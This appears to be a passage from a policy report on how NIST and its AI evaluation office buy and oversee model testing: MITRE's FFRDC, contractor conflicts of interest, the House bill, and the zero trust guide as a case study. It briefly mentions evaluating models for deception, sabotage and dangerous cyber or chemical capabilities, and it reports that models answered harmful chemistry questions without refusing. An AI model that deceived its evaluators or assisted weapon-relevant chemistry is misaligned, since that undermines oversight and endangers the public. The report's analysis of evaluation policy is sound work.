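The manufacturing order is much harder to fit. Its title, "AI manufacturing productivity cybersecurity support services", joins productivity and cybersecurity, which are rather different things. The two are related, since a factory full of networked robots needs protection from hackers. The full work statement might also include more security than the public descriptions do. But NIST's stated goals are higher output and lower costs, and making ten times as many drones is not a cybersecurity goal, even if the factory has to be secure.

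This matters legally because a task order must stay within the scope of its parent contract. Federal law blocks most protests against task orders, but a rival company can protest that an order exceeds that scope. NIST could defend the manufacturing order by pointing to the security part of the work and to the contract's broad terms, which cover research, engineering and technical support. This defense would be stronger if security took up a large part of the budget.

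NIST has also used the contract for other agencies' cybersecurity work. In September 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency paid for an $8.2 million order to support the CVE program, a public catalog of known software flaws (HigherGov, 2025). Another order, worth up to $1.9 million, provides cybersecurity help to the Space Force (HigherGov, 2025). Both orders are further from the NCCoE's work with industry than the original plan suggested, but they are clearly about cybersecurity. The manufacturing order broadens the contract's subject as well as its range of customers.

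Critics of this practice have a strong point about competition, because NIST didn't have to compare MITRE with anyone before giving it the two AI orders, though it might have found MITRE the best choice anyway. HigherGov lists both orders under "full and open competition", but this seems to refer to the original contest for the NCF contract, since the entries give no number of bidders for the orders. That contest drew three bids in 2014, according to HigherGov. A university or nonprofit that specialized in robotics would have had little reason to enter a contest to run a cybersecurity center, and it had no chance to compete for the manufacturing work eleven years later.

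NIST had other ways to support AI in manufacturing. In the same announcement, it said it would soon award up to $70 million over five years for an AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute, with at least as much coming from nonfederal sources. The institute's purpose overlaps with the MITRE center's, and the separate program funding it was set up for manufacturing.

The other objection is that a center loses its focus when its sponsor keeps adding work. If raising drone production belongs in a cybersecurity center, it is hard to say what work doesn't. The drone work also weakens the argument, made by supporters of a new AI center, that the NCF's mission is too narrow for general model evaluation, because testing AI models for dangerous hacking skills is much closer to cybersecurity than making drones is. If NIST is reading the contract correctly, it could probably order at least that testing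 from MITRE now.

Using an existing contract saves a lot of time. The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and the manufacturing order, which NIST presents as a way of carrying out the plan, began ten weeks later. The public notice for a new FFRDC alone takes longer than that, and NIST needed 17 months to get from its first notice to the NCF contract. AI models change quickly enough for this to be a real advantage. The saving was smaller in practice, though, because NIST was apparently still designing the pilots the following March.

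Commerce can also reach MITRE through the Treasury's FFRDC, which Commerce co-sponsors. HigherGov lists a contract that Commerce awarded to MITRE without competition in 2023, for tasks as varied as AI risk management, fisheries data and maps for deep-sea mining. Commerce has since doubled the contract's ceiling to about $408 million. In February 2026 NIST used the contract to order an "AIFAD project" worth up to $1.8 million over two years, according to HigherGov (2026). Neither the meaning of the abbreviation nor the project's purpose is public, so the order can't be counted as AI evaluation. The manufacturing work would have fit more naturally under this contract, since its scope is already broad, but putting it there would not have increased competition.

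Commerce could have an existing center evaluate AI models by formally changing the center's mission, under the same conditions as for a new center. That would take longer than issuing a task order that stretches the existing contract, but probably much less time than finding a new operator and hiring a staff. Other organizations could use the 90-day notice period to say that they could do the work better, but Commerce would not have to hold a competition.

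## The case for keeping AI testing in a government office that buys help as needed

CAISI tests models with its own employees and buys or borrows what they lack. Some people think the government should simply enlarge it. The most detailed plan for doing so is *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo that probably dates from mid-2025. A participant in a part-time policy fellowship wrote it. FAS publishes memos by outside contributors and has now published plans for all three positions.

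### The plan for a larger office

The memo proposes turning what was then CAISI into "CAISI+", which would stay inside NIST but have far more money, staff and computing power. Its staff would test advanced models for dangerous abilities and for behavior such as deception. They would also conduct and fund research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control, and handle emergencies. By law, the director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees.

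The emergency role is a good reason to keep the organization's leadership in government. An engineer at MITRE can write a report for a federal manager, but a government officer should be the one to summon cabinet officials. The emergency role is a much weaker reason to have government staff write and run the tests.

FAS estimates that the National AI Laboratory would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. With the 80 to 150 technical staff FAS proposes, the yearly budget comes to between $800,000 and just over $1 million per technical employee. SEI, which FAS uses as a benchmark for the laboratory, spends less than a quarter of that per person.

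Computing and security presumably account for much of the difference. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers a developer arrives at in training, which a thief could use to run the model. FAS therefore wants a computing facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attacks by foreign governments. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. But researchers whom FAS cites think no existing data center or AI company is secure enough, so the government would have to do new research before it could build one. Without one, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights of advanced models. A contractor would face the same problem, so this part of the cost depends little on who employs the testers.

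FAS's reasons for building on CAISI are mostly practical. The office had done rigorous evaluations and earned the trust of companies and officials. It could extend its voluntary agreements with developers to cover emergency access to models, and it could get classified computers through NIST's ties to the Energy Department's laboratories while it waited for its own. The think tank IFP also considers the office well placed to follow advances in AI, though badly short of money.

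These are good arguments against starting from nothing, but they are weaker against an FFRDC that worked for CAISSI, since it could use the same agreements and contacts. The memo doesn't discuss that option. To attract staff, FAS proposes giving the office special hiring powers and better pay, which would loosen the rules that the National AI Laboratory would avoid by hiring through a contractor.

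The FAS memo suggests that partnerships with technology companies could offset some of the costs. If those companies develop AI models, the office would be taking money from firms whose products it tests, which would undermine the rest of the memo.

FAS wanted CAISI+ to reach full capacity by early 2027, which is no longer achievable. Congress gave the office up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

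### The House bill

A bill in Congress would give the office a legal basis but not the money that FAS wants. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25.

The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST, giving the office its fourth name and bringing back the initials CAISI. Its duties would be close to CAISSI's current ones, but it could run classified as well as unclassified evaluations. Like NIST, it would have no power to regulate. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032 and ends the center's legal mandate five years after the bill becomes law. It also lets the Commerce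 Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's.

Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the cap on experts. He withdrew both, telling the committee that nobody could yet say how much money or how many experts the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want to endanger the bill. At $20 million, the center would have less than a third of the lowest yearly budget in the CAISI+ memo and nothing for the secure facility. The $100 million would have fallen well within FAS's range. Either figure would only be an authorization, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

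The bill tells the director to seek advice from companies, academics and nonprofits, and asks for yearly recommendations on using outside specialists, for example through fellowships and temporary assignments. It doesn't mention contractors or FFRDCs, so NIST could go on buying help under the ordinary purchasing rules, and Commerce could also sponsor an FFRDC. The budget might prevent that sponsorship, since $20 million a year would hardly pay for both the center and even the small version of the National AI Laboratory.

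The bill would also write into law some of the protections that an FFRDC's restrictions are supposed to provide. Information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from public records requests, no government could use it to regulate that developer, and the center could publish it only with the developer's consent. Developers would have more reason to share their secrets, but the center might find it harder to publish an unflattering result. The bill does not cover what a supplier may do with what it learns while helping with a test.

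The full House has not voted on the bill, and the committee vote is the last action listed in AIP's legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and if both chambers haven't passed the bill by then, its supporters will have to start again. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024 that never became law, although House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among that bill's supporters. The developers' support probably reflects some trust in the office, but it is also easy for them to accept voluntary testing by an office that cannot regulate anyone.

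### What the office buys

NIST has been buying parts of evaluations since 2025. That September, it ordered test tasks from Analygence, a small company in Maryland, to measure how well advanced models can carry out cyber operations. The one-year order was worth up to $2,095,338, according to HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025). In a task of this kind, a model might have to find a flaw in a program and exploit it. The order's title covers only the development of tasks, so NIST presumably kept the work of running them and interpreting the results.

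NIST placed this order under an IDIQ contract, as it does with MITRE, but several companies hold such contracts and compete for each order. Only two bid for this one, and NIST had limited the competition to small businesses. That is still more competition than NIST had for its two AI orders from MITRE, each worth nearly five times as much. However, NIST agreed to pay by the hour, which gives a contractor little reason to finish quickly.

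For chemical and biological risks, NIST used a still looser arrangement called a basic ordering agreement. It sets the terms for future orders but is not a contract, so NIST owes the supplier nothing until it orders something. In May 2025, NIST sought help "on an as needed basis" with the pre-release model tests that the office was already conducting (SAM Daily, 2025). On August 14, it signed agreements with five organizations: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements run for one year with four one-year options, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), and have a ceiling of $3 million, which the five apparently share.

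The suppliers develop benchmarks (standardized tests) and advise on how useful a model's answers would be to someone trying to make a weapon. Signature Science (2025) also offers studies in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help, to see whether they can perform like experts. Few government offices could keep staff for such specialized work all year. At least some of the work has gone ahead, since Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists about $332,000 in orders to SecureBio.

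NIST went from solicitation to signed ordering agreements in about three months, whereas the NCF took 17 months to reach a contract. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NCF, because the agreements created no organization and cover far less work. But the three-month timeline is more relevant to an office that needs a set of biology questions before the next model comes out.

The office also needs computers. In February 2026, NIST asked in *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) which companies could run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) for CAISI's evaluations. NIST wanted suppliers that could set up a newly released model quickly, handle sudden increases in use, and keep all their equipment in the United States. Hansen reported for MeriTalk that suppliers must also not keep data from the tests. A test loses much of its value if its questions leak and developers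 train their models on them.

A hosting company would supply only the machines, and CAISI would choose the tests and interpret the results. The notice was market research and did not commit NIST to buy anything. NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026, but there is no public sign that it did. Such a contract would not help with unreleased models anyway, because developers would be very unlikely to give the weights to an ordinary hosting company.

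### What the office borrows

The office also gets help without paying for it, through two cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The first to produce a public result was with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. CAISI and Scale AI announced the agreement in February 2025 and released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem on October 28, 2026.

DualChem is a benchmark of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesize a substance. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 advanced models, which typically answered half the questions correctly. The best got about 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high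 and the benefit low, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

The government chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government also has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. In practice the roles overlapped, since Scale also evaluated the models and publicized its findings. CAISI can draw its own conclusions from DualChem, but the public heard Scale's conclusions first.

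The partnership took 20 months to produce its first benchmark. Free help is slow if the partner serves paying customers first, and NIST can't speed it up by withholding payment. Fenkell said Scale could "easily" do the same in other fields. That may be true now that Scale has done it once, but the company also has an interest in selling the government more tests.

CAISI's other CRADA, signed in March 2026, is with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analyzing data without revealing it. The two are studying how to evaluate an AI system when the model, the test questions or other data must stay secret. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI. Under the agreement, OpenMined contributes software and expertise but has no stated role in judging any particular model.

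OpenMined had already tried one such method with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, as it describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to see. The software ran an open-source model, in place of one of Anthropic's, on a set of biology questions while keeping both the model and the questions private.

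This research could weaken one of the main arguments for an FFRDC, that developers would trust it with their secrets. If an evaluator could test a model without being able to copy it, developers wouldn't have to trust the evaluator as much, and an ordinary office or company could do more of the testing. The method is far from ready, since the pilot was small and OpenMined said such techniques had not been proven practical. It would also do little for tests in which experts need to study a model's inner workings.

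### Suppliers that also work for developers

A serious drawback of buying help piece by piece is that the people who know how to test advanced models often work for the companies that make them. Signature Science advertises checks of AI safeguards in *AI Safety & Performance Consultation Services*, and it said when announcing its NIST agreement that its experts also work with developers to probe models for weaknesses. Scale's position is more awkward because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025, four months after Scale and the government announced their partnership.

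A supplier in this position could favor a customer by writing questions that the customer's model handles well, leaving out a subject where the model is weak, or letting the questions leak. None of these suppliers is known to have done so, but NIST's 2014 argument against profit-seeking hosts for its cybersecurity center applies just as well to AI.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that organizations placed inside AI companies to assess them should have no other significant business with those companies. The letter does not cover government suppliers, but there seems to be little reason to hold them to a lower standard.

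NIST's requirements may even favor suppliers with ties to AI developers. In a March 2025 notice, NIST (2025) sought help testing models' ability to write software and do AI research, including any tendency toward sabotage or deception. Respondents needed experience assessing advanced models, and much of that experience comes from working for developers. NIST did not ask them in the notice to disclose those customers.

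Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that no supplier gets enough work to steer the results. Analygence wrote cyber tasks for one year, and five organizations are available for chemistry and biology. CAISI's staff can compare their work, reject bad questions and stop ordering from anyone they distrust. NIST would find it much harder to replace an FFRDC on a long contract like MITRE's if its judgment proved poor.

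Using several suppliers makes it less likely that one company will dominate the testing, but it does little to prevent leaks, since a supplier needs only one small order to see the questions. Small orders also give suppliers little reason to put the government ahead of other customers. If the five chemical and biological suppliers share $3 million equally over five years, each gets $120,000 a year, and a single developer could easily pay more. The suppliers are also not entirely separate, since Scale AI and SecureBio have worked together on a study of how much AI helps novices with biology.

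Buying help as needed can work if CAISI has enough experts to check what it buys, keeps some test questions that no supplier has seen, and requires suppliers to disclose any work they do for AI developers. NIST could add the disclosure requirement to its next solicitation without waiting for Congress. Hiring enough experts is difficult on a small budget.

### An independent clearinghouse

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want to change who pays the evaluators and who chooses them. Their Federation of American Scientists proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 28, 2026), would have private auditors do the testing. A new clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit those that met them, and assign them to developers. Developers that chose to take part would pay fees to support the system.

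The important step is that the clearinghouse assigns the auditor. A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has reason to be lenient. If the clearinghouse chooses, an auditor can't get more work by pleasing the developer. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with financial auditing, where an independent board, itself overseen by the government, supervises the private firms that audit companies' accounts.

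Garcia and Siegel Singh also distrust a purely governmental solution. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, leaving technical oversight more exposed to party politics. There is some support for this concern at CAISI, where officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). But Garcia and Siegel Singh describe the clearinghouse as federal and want the government to oversee the auditing firms directly, so its independence would depend on who could appoint and dismiss its leaders.

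The other difficulty is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer that expected a harsh audit could decline to join or threaten to leave, and losing its fees would hurt a clearinghouse that depended on them. Accreditation would also need to limit auditors' other business with developers, because consulting work would recreate the conflict of interest. With those limits, the plan would handle suppliers' conflicts better than small NIST orders do. It would suit classified tests less well, because private auditors would need security clearances and access to government secrets.

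AI companies are meanwhile moving toward audits without a clearinghouse. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December 2026 they agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the agreement will expand the practice that Garcia and Siegel Singh want to replace. It could also make CAISSI's task harder, because the new auditors will compete with it for the same few experts, and some of its current suppliers may take the auditing work.

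## How NIST directs MITRE's staff

Under any of the three positions, federal officials would need evaluations from people they do not employ. At the NCF, NIST decides what the center works on, and MITRE decides which of its employees do the work. Federal purchasing rules also limit how closely NIST's staff can supervise MITRE's engineers from day to day.

### From the sponsoring agreement to the task order

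The relationship starts with the sponsoring agreement. Part 35 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires a written agreement that establishes a long-term relationship, defines the center's mission and provides for regular evaluation. The agreement, or the sponsor's own policies, must also cover some practical matters:

- how the two sides would end the relationship, and who would then own the buildings and equipment
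- how the operator identifies any earnings it has kept, and what it may do with them
- the ban on competing for federal contracts
- whether the center may work for anyone besides its sponsor and, if so, for whom and by what procedure

The sponsor may add a list of costs that the operator must clear in advance. The older wording, *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* (2026), allows the sponsor to put all these terms in the main contract or in a separate document. The new wording allows any form that the sponsor labels clearly.

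The term on outside work would matter most for an AI center, because Commerce could use it to stop the center from taking AI developers' money. At the NCF, other agencies bring their proposals to the NCCoE, which then involves MITRE's staff, according to the NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us*. The work must fit the NCF's mission or special skills, and the other agency must give NIST paperwork on whether the work competes with private industry.

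NIST directs MITRE's research through the IDIQ contract and its task orders, not through the agreement. When NIST (2014) announced the upcoming competition that February, it wrote that the center would support a research and engineering agenda "set by NIST". It also expected a ceiling of $2 billion, but the final ceiling was $5 billion. A ceiling that high does little to limit spending, so NIST controls spending mainly through the task orders, which it negotiates before work begins.

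A task order can cover routine work. In September 2024, NIST ordered a year of facilities management at the NCCoE for about $3.4 million, with a ceiling of $5.2 million, according to Govly's *Support Services Contract for NCCOE Facilities Management Awarded to MITRE*. One-year orders give NIST regular chances to change direction or stop, though it could drop a research project more easily than facilities management.

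Under Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul*, which covers service contracts, NIST should, where practicable, write these orders to describe the outcome it wants and include measurable standards. The orders should not tell MITRE how to reach that outcome or how much effort to spend. For a practice guide, the outcome might be a certain number of working systems and a finished manuscript. Outcomes are harder to specify for research whose results nobody can predict.

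On June 23, 2026, the government proposed making the new Part 37 permanent, and it took comments for a month, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The wording of Part 37, like that of Part 35, could still change.

Once an order is running, NIST's contracting officer is the official who can change its terms or commit more money. Contracting officers usually appoint a representative with technical knowledge, who checks the work, reviews the bills and reports problems. Each NCCoE project also has a NIST principal investigator, a lead scientist who oversees development and manages a team that includes MITRE's experts, according to the NCCoE's *About the Center*. The same NIST employee could be both the representative and the principal investigator.

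Before each renewal, NIST must review whether the center has stayed objective and independent, responds quickly, keeps up with its field and understands its sponsor, in addition to need, cost and alternatives. NIST must also confirm that the center still meets the conditions for creating such a center. If NIST decided to end its sponsorship, it would have to tell the other agencies that use the center and give them a chance to take over. If none did, the center would have to close.

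This review is NIST's greatest formal power over MITRE, but it is hard to use. If NIST had ended the sponsorship after ten years, the NCCoE would have lost many of its engineers and the people who run its building. NIST completed its last review in 2024 and does not appear to have published it, so outsiders can't judge how seriously NIST considered alternatives to MITRE. The task orders probably give NIST more influence in practice, since NIST can refuse one without putting the whole center at risk.

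### The limit on daily supervision

MITRE supervises its own engineers. Part 37 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation forbids agencies to contract for "personal services" unless a statute allows it. A contract falls under this ban if the government supervises or controls the contractor's employees as though they were its own, or appears to. The ban keeps agencies from using contractors to get around the laws that require them to hire employees through open competition.

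Fairly continuous supervision of several contractor employees is often a key sign that an agency has broken the rule. But ordering a specific piece of work and reviewing it is normal, so officials have to use judgment. The rule doesn't list permitted requests, but it implies roughly the following for a NIST scientist working with MITRE's engineers.

| What the NIST scientist wants | Whom to ask |
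|---|---|
| An explanation of why a test failed | The MITRE engineer |
| Corrections to a draft that the order covers | The MITRE engineer |
| A different specialist on the project | MITRE's manager |
| Different working hours, or action on an engineer's poor performance | MITRE's manager |
| Work outside the order, or more money for it | NIST's contracting officer |

MITRE's managers would presumably agree to most reasonable requests, so the rule matters most when NIST and MITRE disagree. A NIST scientist who finds a MITRE engineer's tests sloppy can reject the results and complain to MITRE, but can't reassign the engineer.

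The conditions in Rockville make this distinction hard to maintain. The wording before the rewrite listed warning signs of a personal services contract, such as working at the agency's site, using its equipment, and meeting a need that would last more than a year. Much of MITRE's work at the NCCoE fits that description. This doesn't make the contract improper, because FFRDCs are expected under their rules to do work integral to the sponsor's mission and to use its facilities. But it means that the main difference between MITRE and NIST engineers working side by side is who supervises them.

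NIST and MITRE describe that supervision in overlapping terms. NIST's principal investigator "manages" the team, while MITRE has advertised for a leader of its NCCoE work to give its engineers overall direction and ensure the quality of what they produce. These descriptions are compatible if NIST manages the project and MITRE manages the people, though engineers might not notice the difference day to day.

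The posting also makes MITRE's leader jointly responsible for developing the NCCoE's vision and strategic objectives, which goes beyond supporting an agenda set by NIST. NIST can turn down MITRE's advice, and an operator that knows the work well should have useful ideas about what to do next. But MITRE also has a financial interest in recommending work it could be paid to do.

Another part of the rule could make a new AI center harder to justify. Part 37 bars agencies from awarding contracts for "advisory and assistance services", which include studies, evaluations and technical support, to bypass limits on federal staff numbers or pay. Bypassing those limits is close to one of FAS's reasons for the National AI Laboratory. Commerce could still justify an FFRDC by showing a special research need, but its case would be weaker if its main reason were that it couldn't pay its own staff enough.

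The experts Commerce could hire under the House bill would be federal employees, so CAISSI could direct their work hour by hour.

### The zero trust guide, from problem to publication

NIST's practice guide on "zero trust" security, SP 1800-35, shows how the two staffs divide a project. Traditional security protects the edge of a company's network and largely trusts whatever is inside. Under zero trust, the network checks who is using an employee's laptop and whether the laptop is secure each time it requests access to something, even inside the office. If the laptop later fails a check, it loses access.

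The problem came from the government's needs. According to the NCCoE's project page, NIST researchers began working on zero trust in late 2018 with federal agencies and the Federal CIO Council, which represents agencies' chief information officers. The NCCoE and the council held a technical meeting with vendors in November 2019. The work with the council also produced SP 800-207, NIST's publication explaining the principles of zero trust.

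*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Kerman, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) set out a draft plan for the project in March 2020. Alper Kerman, Oliver Borchert and Scott Rose of NIST wrote it with Eileen Division and Allen Tan of MITRE, so MITRE's staff helped define the project before NIST invited companies to join it. NIST gave the public until May 14 to comment, a month longer than it had first planned, and issued the final plan on October 21.

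The same day, NIST published a Federal Register notice, *National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) Zero Trust Cybersecurity* (2020), inviting companies to take part. Companies had to offer products already on the market and explain which part of a zero trust system they would supply. NIST accepted suitable companies in the order they applied, up to the number it needed for each kind of product. Companies with an existing NCCoE partnership got no priority.

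Each company then signed a CRADA with NIST, promising to provide its product, give the other participants access to its experts, and train NIST's staff to operate the product where necessary. NIST promised laboratory space, computers and staff support. The notice does not mention MITRE, so companies knew from the start that they were making an agreement with the government. NCCoE first announced 18 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, and six more joined later.

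The laboratory work took most of the time. The team started with an empty laboratory and created four imaginary companies, a branch office, and a coffee shop where employees might use the internet (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, 2025). It began with products for managing users' identities, which many companies already have, then added cloud services and more complicated designs, and built 19 example systems in all. Vendors helped install and configure their products and stayed involved to fix problems, according to the NCCoE's *How We Work*.

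The team tested the systems with situations such as a thief using a stolen password or a laptop failing a security check while in use. Some tests used Mandiant software that imitates attackers. The team controlled this software over a separate connection so that it wouldn't have to open holes in the systems' defenses.

Mandiant was also one of the 24 participating companies, and Google, another participant, bought it in 2022. This is a small concern for a guide that doesn't rank products, but it would be serious for an AI evaluator that took its testing software from a developer.

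Borchert and colleagues acknowledge that many products in the first phase would not connect to each other in the way zero trust requires. One system built around Zscaler's products had no full protection for laptops, because none of the participating companies offered any that worked with Zscaler. This gap resulted partly from how NIST chose participants, since it could only build with what companies had volunteered. In another system, Microsoft's device management software could pass warnings to Forescout's tools but could not receive them.

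The NCCoE published parts of the guide while work continued. It took comments on one volume until the end of October 2023, according to its *Open for Public Comment* (2023). MeriTalk reported that a fourth preliminary version, in August 2024, covered 17 of the example systems. The NCCoE asked for comments on another draft before the final guide came out on June 10, 2025, according to NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2025). That was more than five years after the draft plan and nearly seven after the first work with the CIO Council.

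The finished guide has 95 authors:

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| NIST | 5 |
| MITRE | 10 |
| Two other contractors (Scarfone Cybersecurity and Dakota Consulting) | 2 |
| The 24 participating companies | 78 |

MITRE probably did a large share of the engineering and writing, since it had twice as many authors as NIST, though an author list doesn't show how much each person did. NIST kept control of the steps that required public authority. It issued the invitation, chose the companies, signed the agreements and published the result.

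NIST's own scientists also preserved knowledge on this project at least as well as MITRE did, although NIST hired MITRE partly to preserve the center's knowledge when people left. All three NIST employees who wrote the 2020 plan were still authors in 2025. So was Tan of MITRE, but Division had left MITRE by then. Borchert and colleagues thank Division and eight other MITRE employees, and mark five of the nine as having left. This is only one project, and people leave most employers over five years.

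### Who works at the center

NIST planned from the start to keep a core of its own employees. Its spokeswoman Jennifer Huergo told Selinger (2014), a journalist covering the award, that the operator's experts would "augment" this group.

MITRE expected to provide 40 security professionals, but neither organization seems to publish a current figure for comparison. HigherGov estimates 52 full-time staff for each of the two AI orders of late 2025, which would put MITRE's total above 100 at that time, without counting the NCCoE's regular projects. But HigherGov may have calculated these estimates from the orders' value, and many of the people on the manufacturing order were probably in Virginia. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to how many MITRE engineers work beside NIST's staff in Rockville.

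Universities play a smaller part than the 2014 announcements suggested. Besides its partnership with the University System of Maryland, MITRE set up an Academic Affiliates Council to support and advise it, with nine other universities including MIT, Purdue and Berkeley, according to the University of Delaware (2014), which was also a member. But the zero trust guide lists nobody from a university as an author or in its acknowledgements. NIST, contractors and vendors did that work, though academics may have contributed more to other projects, particularly on training.

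An AI center would probably need universities more than the cybersecurity center does, because researchers still disagree about how to measure what an AI model can do, whereas zero trust projects combine products whose makers know how they work. MITRE could bring in academics through subcontracts or temporary posts. NIST would then be one step further from the people doing the work, since MITRE would have to pass NIST's instructions on to their university.

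### Setting the goal and leaving the method to the center

The experts whom FAS cites advise leaving the method to the center, with good reason. Engineers in the laboratory usually learn things that the sponsor couldn't have known when it wrote the order, and having to get the sponsor's approval for every change would slow them down. Leaving the method to the center also fits the federal preference for orders that describe outcomes, and it keeps officials from drifting into daily supervision.

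In the zero trust project, NIST had already set out the principles and wanted working examples of them. The team then learned in the laboratory which products could work together, and changed its designs as it went.

An agency that only sets goals risks gradually losing the people who can tell good work from bad. Technical staff like to do technical work, and if all of it happens at the contractor, some of them will move there or stop keeping up with the field. After a few renewals, the agency might have to rely on the contractor's own account of its performance. Part 35 requires government expertise but doesn't set a minimum number of experts or a way to test their knowledge.

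NIST avoided this problem on zero trust because its scientists did some of the work themselves. Rose and Borchert also co-wrote SP 800-207, so they knew the subject at least as well as the people they were overseeing. Outsiders could check the work too, because the NCCoE published detailed test results and instructions for rebuilding each system. Companies that disagreed had several chances to comment.

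Separating the goal from the method is harder when the work is evaluating AI models. Suppose NIST asks whether a model can break into a certain kind of industrial control system. One tester gives the model a single attempt with no special tools and reports that it can't. Another gives it 200 attempts, software for analyzing programs and carefully written instructions, and reports that it can. Both have answered NIST's question, but NIST would learn very little from their answers without knowing how each ran the test.

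NIST would therefore have to agree with the center beforehand on the tools, the number of attempts and what counts as success. This would reduce the freedom that FAS's experts wanted laboratories to have, but it seems unavoidable if tests of different models are to be comparable. NIST could put these conditions in the task order as performance standards and leave the engineers to run the tests, so it wouldn't need to supervise them continuously.

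CAISSI would also need a few people who could repeat some of the tests and notice when a result looked wrong. They could not keep up this skill just by reading reports. Putting federal scientists on the project team, as the NCCoE does, is probably the most useful part of its arrangement for an AI center to copy, and it costs much less than having federal staff do everything.

### What would change for a finding about one company's model

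Borchert and colleagues state that the NCCoE "does not certify, validate, or endorse products or services," so readers of the zero trust guide have to decide for themselves which products suit them. By contrast, if CAISSI reported that a company's new model could help an amateur attack a power grid, it would be judging the product, and the company could lose customers or have to delay the release.

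Vendors would have to play a smaller role in an AI evaluation center than they do at the NCCoE. For the zero trust guide, companies volunteered, helped set up their own products, fixed problems during the work and became authors. When several offered the same kind of product, the NCCoE sometimes asked them to work out a solution together. This is a good way to build a working system, but an evaluation needs more distance from the developer. The developer would still have to provide access and answer technical questions, and it should have a chance to correct factual errors. It should not help choose the tests, improve the model during the evaluation or write the conclusions.

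NIST also could not rely on volunteers if it wanted to evaluate the models that mattered most. A Chinese developer is unlikely to sign a CRADA, and an American one might decline if it expected a bad result. If anyone can download a model, NIST can test it without the developer's help, as it did with DeepSeek's models. NIST needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, which gives the developer some bargaining power over the test conditions.

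Public comment would have to come at a different stage. The NCCoE spent years publishing drafts, but the government gets at most 30 days with a model under the June 2026 order, and a draft that described a dangerous ability in detail could help people misuse it. CAISSI could instead ask for comments on its general test methods before a particular model arrived. The developer and a few cleared experts could then review the results privately.

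Whether a finding came from the government or the contractor would matter much more at an AI evaluation center. Part 37 requires special oversight when a contractor's report could influence a government decision, and federal officials must make the decision. Agencies also have to mark documents that contractors produce or disclose the contractor's part in them. A list of authors and their employers is enough disclosure for the zero trust guide, but a developer disputing an AI evaluation would want to know whether MITRE's engineers had reached the finding, whether NIST had changed it, and why.

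The clearest solution would be for the center to sign its own technical report and for CAISI to publish a separate conclusion or send one to the developer, with reasons for any disagreement. The ban on personal services would offer the engineers some protection, because a federal official who disliked their result would have to go to their managers and couldn't order them to change it. But those managers would be hoping for the next task order, so the current one should require the center to keep its original report on file even if CAISI rejects it.

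## What the center has delivered, and at what cost

MITRE's task orders at the NCCoE have cost the government an average of about $22 million a year. The center has published a great deal, but neither NIST nor anyone outside it seems to have measured how much the publications improve security.

### What NIST has spent

In 2014, NIST chose MITRE over two other bidders, placed three orders at once, and agreed to reimburse MITRE's costs on all of them, according to SAM Daily's *NIST/NCCoE Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2014).

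| Order | Ceiling price | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Projects for particular industries ("use cases") | $6.1 million | 2 years |
| Building blocks | $5.5 million | 2 years |
| Operations management and facilities planning | $17.6 million | 5 years |

The order for operations and facilities accounted for most of the $29 million, but it also lasted the longest. NIST planned to spend up to $5.8 million a year on engineering and $3.5 million a year on running the center.

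Spending then grew. By March 2025 the government had obligated, or legally committed, about $233 million under the contract, according to HigherGov, which also gives a figure of $229 million. Either total averages about $22 million a year over ten and a half years.

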